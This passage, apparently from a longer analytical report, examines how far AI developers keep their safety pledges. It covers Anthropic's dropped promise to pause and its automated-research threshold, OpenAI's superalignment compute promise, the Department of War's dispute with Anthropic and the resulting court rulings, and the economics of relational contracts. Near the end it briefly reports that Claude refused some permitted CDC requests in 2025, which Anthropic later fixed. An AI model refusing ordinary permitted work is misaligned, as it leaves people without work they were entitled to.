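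Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it made explicit that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction, though its previous Risk Report had already done so. It also narrowed who is entitled to a fully unredacted report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. They must consult the trust but do not need its consent. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

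### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Under Anthropic's new policy, one way for AI to cross the threshold for automated research is to double the pace of AI progress. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which companies use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, multiplying effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81.

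Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

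On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had reported that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. But the promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model that Anthropic has or will imminently develop. Whether they now apply depends on what the company expects and when, and Anthropic did not state in the filing how large an acceleration it expected or give a date.

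Reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious research on security, record all critical AI development work and use AI to check the records, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It must also publish its progress, subject to outside review, but it does not have to pause. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to pause at a similar threshold if it could not provide safeguards beyond ASL-3. The comparison is approximate because the company has since revised the threshold's definition. Anthropic removed the general promise to pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the threshold.

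The warning sign, dramatic acceleration, also overlaps with commercial success. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that has told investors its business depends on dramatic acceleration would find it hard to treat that acceleration as a reason to stop. A time-inconsistent promise is most likely to be broken in this situation.

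### A broken promise or an honest revision

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He defended the change partly by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could bring enormous costs or a pause. A company can report a danger more candidly when doing so does not oblige it to stop.

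This argument has some merit, because a pledge whose tests the company runs itself depends on the company's honesty. But it would also count against almost any costly safety rule. An owner who has to close a factory if its boiler fails inspection has a reason to pass the boiler, so someone else usually inspects it. Anthropic has begun to use outside reviews, but the reviewers can only comment on its conclusions and cannot reverse them.

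Critics saw this as a broken promise. In their view, the conditional pause distinguished the policy from a statement of good intentions, and some people had treated it as binding when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it. They argued that a policy described as a "living document" might be expected to change its tests and safeguards, but not to drop its central commitment. If managers could delete the condition whenever they disliked the result, they had only committed to doing what they thought best at the time.

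Williams and Freund started closer to the critics' view and ended closer to Karnofsky's. They agree that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. In their view, the company could either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.

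They still thought Anthropic could have promised more. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could have kept either promise regardless of what its rivals did. They also wanted it to campaign harder for regulation, since Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem.

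Much of the disagreement about version 3.0 arises because people compare it with different baselines. The new policy may leave the public little worse off, and better informed, than what Anthropic would probably have done under the old one, but it is a large retreat from what Anthropic had led people to expect. Anthropic also removed the pause commitment before the situation that was supposed to justify removing it had occurred. It wrote that the scenario of a careful developer pausing while others raced ahead had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

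Anthropic's three reasons were that it had learned that danger is hard to measure, that governments were slow and that some safeguards were beyond its capacity. These explain why the pledge had become hard to keep, but the difficulty of measuring danger is, if anything, a reason for more caution. Anthropic's reasons did not include a finding that powerful models were safer than it had feared. The public lost a protection without evidence that it needed it less, and a commitment can fail this way even when the company explains its reasons honestly.

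### Whether anyone held Anthropic up

An investor or supplier can press for a weaker pledge without mentioning the safety policy, by making money or computing capacity depend on a model's release. No public evidence shows that either did so before the February rewrite, and the dates weaken the case that existing contracts forced the rewrite. Anthropic's large minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft began between April and November 2026, and its SpaceX lease dates from May. Anthropic may have been negotiating some of these contracts in February, and it knew that it would need more computing power. But most of the fixed bills that would now make a pause so expensive came after it dropped its promise to pause.

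Those bills matter more for the future. At roughly $8.5 billion a quarter for the three cloud suppliers alone, they would make restoring the old pledge much harder for Anthropic than keeping it would have been in 2023. The policy provides a modest check by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with it. But a take-or-pay contract can pass that review, because nothing in it contradicts the policy, and still make caution more expensive.

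Pressure from rivals is far better documented, since Anthropic gave it as the reason for changing course. This pressure is competitive rather than a form of hold-up, and it still shapes the company's position. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

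In July 2023 OpenAI made a pledge that did not depend on what its rivals did. It announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

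The promise contained a number but did not set out how much the team would get each year. Outsiders did not know how much capacity OpenAI had secured or how much the team used. OpenAI could therefore postpone delivery for months without clearly breaking its word. The wording also based the amount on the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was entitled to 20, which would be only 2% of the total once the company had 1,000.

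The temptation to break this promise was also constant. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use any chips that went to the safety researchers for products or new models, so managers always had a reason to put the transfer off. A promise to pause, by contrast, requires no sacrifice until a dangerous model appears. Managers had this reason to delay even without pressure from a supplier or investor, and there is no public evidence of such pressure.

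OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has an exception for rivals' behavior, similar to the one in the second version of Anthropic's policy. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

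These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's footnote, which a rival could trigger just by being about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Two companies with such clauses could also lead each other to weaken their safeguards. If a careless developer has safeguards rated 4 on some scale and OpenAI lowers its own from 10 to 6, a third company could cite OpenAI's 6 and lower its own to 7. Each would still be more careful than the company it cited, but the public would be less protected.

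### How well companies have kept joint pledges

Comparing companies that made the same promises can show whether one company's record is unusual. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

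The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did. This matters most for security, because a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. The 17% is therefore poor evidence of how well companies guard their models, and better evidence that the public cannot check. Scores can also be too high, since a company may earn points for announcing a practice that it follows badly.

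Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check in one respect, because the signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks by March 2026, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had none, even if all 12 companies had signed in Seoul.

Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessed 12 published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Two of the most common gaps were the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk and the failure to specify which capabilities would make a company pause development. The criteria are a high standard for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did. But if a pledge states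 no limit, it is hard to show that a company has broken it.

When someone alleges a breach, the dispute tends to be about what the pledge meant. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and did not publish a detailed account of its safety tests until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of violating the commitment to transparency it had made in Seoul. Google had called the early release experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. No one had the authority under those commitments to decide who was right.

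## Governments as contract partners

A government could give someone that authority by passing a law. But the US government also buys AI models from the companies it might regulate, so it has its own interests to protect. In February 2026, when the Department of War and Anthropic could not agree on a contract term, the department threatened the company with powers that no private customer has.

### What makes a state different

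Suppose the jam factory also governed the district. It could still demand cheaper jars, but it could also tax the glassworks, stop it from shipping jars elsewhere, or order other firms not to buy from it. A government can therefore weaken a supplier's outside option, while the worst an ordinary customer can do is leave.

A government tenant can extract more from a data centre's owner if it can scare away other users. A data centre that earns 100 a year from its tenant, and would earn 70 from the next best one, loses 30 a year if the tenant leaves. If the tenant is a government that can cut that 70 to 20 by scaring away most other users, refusing its demands could cost the owner 80 a year, even though the building is no more specialised than before.

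In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described how a state's bargaining power can grow over time. A country that wants a foreign company to open a copper mine has to offer low taxes, because the company could dig elsewhere and may find no copper. Once the mine is profitable, the original terms look too generous and the company cannot move the mine, so the government raises the company's taxes. Vernon called this the **obsolescing bargain**.

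The bargain does not become obsolete in every industry. Stephen Kobrin found in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) that foreign manufacturers' bargaining power does not inherently decline in this way. A company that keeps bringing in new technology still has something to withhold. An AI developer has already paid to train its current model, much as a mine owner has already paid to build the mine, but it is also like Kobrin's manufacturers because the government will want its next model too.

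US procurement law lets an agency end most of its contracts because its needs have changed, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. This is called **termination for convenience**. The agency pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Courts rarely interfere unless the agency acted in bad faith. A supplier that builds something only the government can use therefore has much less protection than one with a take-or-pay contract.

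The government can also change the law after signing a contract. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset, called supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the banks that no longer had enough capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

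The leading opinion treated the contracts as promises to bear the cost if the rules changed, and the justices did not say that Congress had to leave the law alone. A promise not to use a sovereign power at all is much harder to enforce, because courts require it to be unmistakable. The most a company can usually get, then, is government insurance against a change in the law, and it may have to sue for years to collect.

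Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a safety term. If an agency promised not to use a model to spy on citizens and then did so, paying damages to the developer would not help those citizens.

### How the dispute between Anthropic and the department began

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

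The department's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026, its users could analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system might choose a target and launch the strike itself. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce them technically.

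The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The ceiling did not guarantee Anthropic any particular amount of business.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

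Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, began exchanging draft terms by email in December. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that covered all its competitors.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

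Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agreed to its own deal with the department within hours of the government's action (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

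Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. They did not reach an agreement, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

### Why two laws produced two results

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed managing the military's AI supply during a war against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

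The final rulings also differed, partly because Congress defined a supply chain risk differently in the two laws. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one on September 25.

| | Section 3252, first enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Section 4713, from a 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
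| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from an agency's information technology |
| Who reviews the decision | Federal district courts | The D.C. Circuit alone |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | Two of three judges upheld it |

Lin read the older law as covering covert attacks on government systems, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and doing so did not make it an adversary. She also found that the department had skipped required steps, including seriously considering less drastic measures.

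Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. He and Judge Neomi Rao treated this as manipulating a product in a way that could deny the department its use. The definition required no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

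Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had listed "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage", so it meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the law pointed to other threats.

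Wording explains only part of the split, since both courts applied the same Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The department had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the memo justifying the designation included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

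The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before its designation. Lin said it should have, because nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping it. The D.C. Circuit accepted a chance to respond afterward. The department sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic answered them, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider.

The two courts also considered different measures. Lin considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic, an order that the government's lawyers conceded had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. If both rulings stand, the department can stop buying Claude and keep its contractors from using it on department work, but cannot order them to cut all ties with Anthropic.

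On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

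### The case against the department

Anthropic had invested in the relationship on the understanding that its two restrictions would apply. It had developed models for national security work and gone through a long vetting process, and much of this work would be useless to other customers. The restrictions were in place when the department awarded it the July 2025 agreement, and the department insisted on removing them only afterwards.

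The department also threatened far more than the loss of its own business. The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. An ordinary buyer could not have done this much damage by ending its contract. Lin drew the same distinction in legal terms when she held that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power".

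If the department had wanted only a more accommodating supplier, it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

The threats were also hard to reconcile. Under the Defense Production Act, the government would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, but by designating Anthropic it treated Claude as a danger. Michael's March 4 email suggests that the designation may have been a bargaining tool, because he was still trying to sign a contract with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

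Still, what happened in February is better described as an attempt to coerce a supplier than as hold-up, although Anthropic's sunk investment added to the pressure. The department first asked for the new term when discussing a new deployment, and a buyer is entitled to set conditions for its next purchase. Anthropic did not give in, so the department got no better terms. Most of the leverage came from the government's power over other customers rather than from anything Anthropic had built for the department.

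### The case against Anthropic

The department's best argument rests on its dependence on Claude, which was already running in classified systems and would take months to replace. As with the newspaper and its press, even a short interruption at the wrong moment could do serious harm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

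The restrictions were also vague in borderline cases. A contract may prohibit mass surveillance without specifying how many people must be monitored for the surveillance to count as "mass", or whether an analyst may search data that another agency has already collected. If a commander had to decide within minutes, somebody would have to interpret the term, and the department did not want that person to work for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to this uncertainty when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

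Two incidents made the concern more concrete. In December, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record, cited in Bot Mutiny, identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials could reasonably worry about what would happen next time.

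The department also needed future versions of Claude. Anthropic decides during training what those versions will refuse to do, and the D.C. Circuit's majority observed that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". This is close to Kobrin's finding about manufacturers. Anthropic would keep some leverage as long as the department wanted better models, whereas a mine owner loses leverage once the government has the mine.

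However, the evidence showed that Anthropic could neither change a deployed model nor shut it down. The department's most alarming accusation had been Michael's warning that the company might disable Claude during an operation, and the government's lawyers stopped relying on that accusation. New versions went into service only after the department and outside cloud providers had tested them. Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

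Anthropic wanted to keep two old restrictions and gave up most of the others, so it was not asking for better terms than it had before. It also offered to help the department move to a competitor, which a supplier trying to exploit its customer's dependence would be unlikely to do. Anthropic therefore did not hold up the department, although the department had reason to worry that it could be held up someday.

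Both sides may have cared less about the two uses themselves than about residual control rights, meaning the right to decide unclear cases. Neither side trusted the other with that right. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic prohibited, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, accepting the restrictions would have barely constrained the department in foreseeable cases.

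An early analysis by the legal publication Lawfare similarly recognised that relying on Claude could cause problems for the government, but found serious legal faults in how Hegseth and Trump responded. A supplier's reservations can justify choosing another supplier without justifying punishment.

### The cost of switching

The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The department and its contractors had until September 29 to finish, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. By June, the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, according to Michael, who said systems from OpenAI and Google were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption.

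If Michael was right, Claude was not very specific to the department's systems, Hegseth was correct that he had other suppliers, and Anthropic's leverage would have lasted only a few months. But Michael had a reason to play down the difficulty of switching, because he had written the risk memo behind the designation. The government also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the department during the transition, which suggests that switching was not easy.

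Other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model it was providing for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it that month. Amodei also discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. Having a better model gave Anthropic new bargaining power after it had lost a customer for another one.

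### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), describes a contract that allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI nevertheless announced limits much like Anthropic's, ruling out use of the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions.

The published contract language barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department is the customer and can change its own policy, so this term leaves much of the decision to it. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

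OpenAI relied more on technical and practical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place, and involve employees with security clearances. In one respect, this gave OpenAI more power than Anthropic, which could not monitor or block what the department did with Claude. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

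The comparison weakens the department's argument that it could not accept a supplier having any influence over how its models behaved. The department may have found OpenAI's arrangement acceptable because the contract formally gave it the final say on lawful uses, or because it trusted OpenAI more. Either way, a competitor was ready to sign, so the department could refuse Anthropic's terms and still have a leading model.

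Anthropic kept its restrictions, but they no longer protect anyone when the department uses other companies' models. A company can therefore keep a commitment while its customers switch to other suppliers. Henderson described the next supplier's choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Even developers that the department never threatens will know what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

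### Voluntary testing

The government also asks developers for access to their models without buying anything. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the institute the power to block a release, which the British institute described earlier also lacked.

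A public tester can learn from such testing what the newest models can do, and a developer can learn about faults it has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found a way for attackers to take control of computer sessions that the company's ChatGPT Agent could access. OpenAI had invited the search, and it fixed the problem within one business day without the tester needing to threaten it.

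These agreements also create little for either side to exploit, because testing requires some preparation but no expensive plant that would be stranded if the developer withdrew. The government's leverage comes from its other roles. The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers most US export controls on commercial technology. A company that refused to cooperate with one part of the department would still need permission from another part for some of its business.

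### Early access and export controls

The government went further in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so developers were formally free to decline.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

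The withdrawal came after Anthropic had paid to train the models and customers had begun relying on them, which resembles the late stage of Vernon's bargain. A developer can argue about access more easily before it has built a model than when it loses sales every day the model is off the market. Compute contracts weaken the developer's position further. During another 19-day withdrawal, Anthropic would owe about $1.8 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

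The action could affect how other companies saw the framework even if it was not a punishment for refusing access. Suppose a developer expects to lose 5 by giving early access, through delay and the risk of a leak. If it believes there is a 10% chance that refusing would lead the government to impose a loss of 100, its expected loss from refusing is 10. It will therefore cooperate, even though the framework is voluntary and no official has threatened it. If it put the chance at 2%, its expected loss from refusing would be only 2, and it would refuse.

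One publicised sanction can raise that estimate for every developer. Officials then need to make fewer explicit threats, which leaves outsiders with less evidence of pressure. The number of companies that have joined the framework does not show how many joined freely. A better test is whether a company that declined could expect the same treatment on export licences, contracts and unrelated regulation as it would have received without the framework.

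By that test, the June framework was at best partly voluntary. Developers had no legal duty to join, but they had reason to fear what a dissatisfied government could do. Lin's ruling gives them some protection against open retaliation for what they say in public. It would help much less if an agency quietly delayed a licence and gave a plausible security reason.

Pressure of this kind could still improve safety, depending on what the officials in charge want. Early access might reveal a dangerous capability before millions of people could use it, and a developer that wanted to release its model immediately might allow the tests only because it feared the consequences of refusing. But the government can use the same power to seek weaker safeguards, as the Department of War did when it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

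Some members of Congress have proposed a law with published criteria and a right of appeal, under which developers would at least know what was required and when they had complied. The framework offered much less certainty. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a developer facing a demand could not easily tell whether its rivals had received the same one.

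## Reputation, repeated dealing and hostages

Most of the coffee mills kept their promises with little help from the courts. In economics, a relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings, without a court to enforce it. Most safety pledges have little other protection, so they depend on how much a company would lose if people stopped trusting it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

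Suppose a company earns *V* more in each period if others trust it than if they do not. Breaking a promise would bring a one-time gain of *G* but end that trust for good. Let *d* be the weight the company puts on the next period, so that if *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The lost trust would cost it *dV* next period, *d*²*V* in the period after that, and so on. These losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*) × *V*, so the company keeps its promise if

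*G* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *V*

If *d* is 0.9 and *V* is 2, the right-hand side is 9 × 2 = 18. The party therefore keeps its promise when the temptation is 10 but breaks it when the temptation is 20.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, derive a similar condition for an agreement that either of two parties might break. The sum of what each would gain by breaking it must not exceed the value of everything they would jointly lose. Jonathan Levin and others had also reduced the parties' separate conditions to a single total. Only the total matters because one party can pay the other to keep the agreement. Suppose breaking it would gain the glassworks 10 and the jam factory 6, and the relationship is worth 1 per period to each. The glassworks would lose only 9 in future dealings, so it would break the agreement. If the jam factory pays it an extra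 0.2 per period, the glassworks would lose 10.8 and the jam factory 7.2, so both keep the agreement. The public has no comparable way to pay an AI developer to keep a safety pledge.

Good alternatives also make informal promises harder to keep. A developer with several possible suppliers is less exposed to hold-up, but it has less to lose by falling out with any one of them. If better alternatives reduce *V* from 2 to 1, the relationship can survive a temptation of at most 9.

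Ownership also affects how much a party gains by breaking an informal promise. Suppose a batch of jars is worth 10 to the jam factory and 4 elsewhere, and the factory has informally promised to pay 9. If the glassworks owns the jars, a factory that breaks its promise still has to buy them. If the two then split the gain from trade equally, the price is 7 and the factory saves 2. If the factory owns the jars, it can take them without paying and save 9. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its superalignment team resembled the second case. OpenAI already controlled the chips, so it could break the promise by keeping them, and the researchers could do little except leave.

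Klein and Leffler (1981) apply this reasoning to product quality in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Suppose a good jar costs 6 to make and a poor one costs 4, and customers cannot tell them apart until after buying them. At a competitive price of 6, an honest glassworks has no future profit to lose, so it gains 2 by cheating. At a price of 6.25, it earns 0.25 per jar in every future period, which is worth 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 today. This is more than the 2 it would still gain by cheating, so it stays honest. Intense competition can therefore make promises less reliable by eliminating the profit a cheat would lose.

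### Why an AI race weakens pledges

A pledge can hold for years and then fail even if the company's managers are as honest as before. If the temptation to break it starts at 10 and grows by 25% a year, it stays below 18 for two years and reaches 19.5 in the third. As models become more capable, holding one back may mean giving up more revenue. The value of being trusted may also grow, because customers will use capable models for more sensitive work, but the pledge is in danger if the temptation grows faster.

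The weight on the future also depends on whether the company expects its reputation to keep mattering. Suppose a developer believes that the first company to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. If it sees a 30% chance each year that the race will end this way, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the largest temptation it can resist falls from 18 to 3.4. This could lead it to break its promise even if it is wrong about the race. If everyone knew exactly when the race would end, the promise might fail immediately. Nobody would trust the company in the final year, so it would have no reputation to protect in the year before, and the same logic applies to every earlier year.

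In Klein and Leffler's model, customers share information at no cost, so everyone soon learns of any cheating. They note that cheating becomes more profitable if customers communicate poorly or forget. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the company's expected loss in the example is 9, so a temptation of 10 is enough to make it breach. People can judge a jar once they own it, but they may use a model for years without learning whether the developer shortened its tests.

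Outsiders can therefore damage a company's reputation more reliably for openly revising a commitment than for quietly neglecting it. Anthropic published its decision to drop the promise to pause, so anyone could object. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team had been short of chips only after the team's leaders had left.

Developers also share a reputation to some extent. If customers cannot tell which company made a bad product, they may stop buying from the whole industry, and the company responsible bears only part of the loss. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to strict rules for every developer, including the careful ones.

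### Who punishes a broken pledge

Some of the best figures on customer reactions come from the weekend after OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War. On Saturday, February 28, 2026, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily figure of 9%, according to Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). ChatGPT downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store grew 775% on Saturday.

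These percentages are changes from an unknown starting level, so the actual changes may have been smaller than they sound. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 295% increase raises that to about four in a thousand. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that more than 1.5 million people took part in the boycott, but some may have joined the online campaign without cancelling a subscription.

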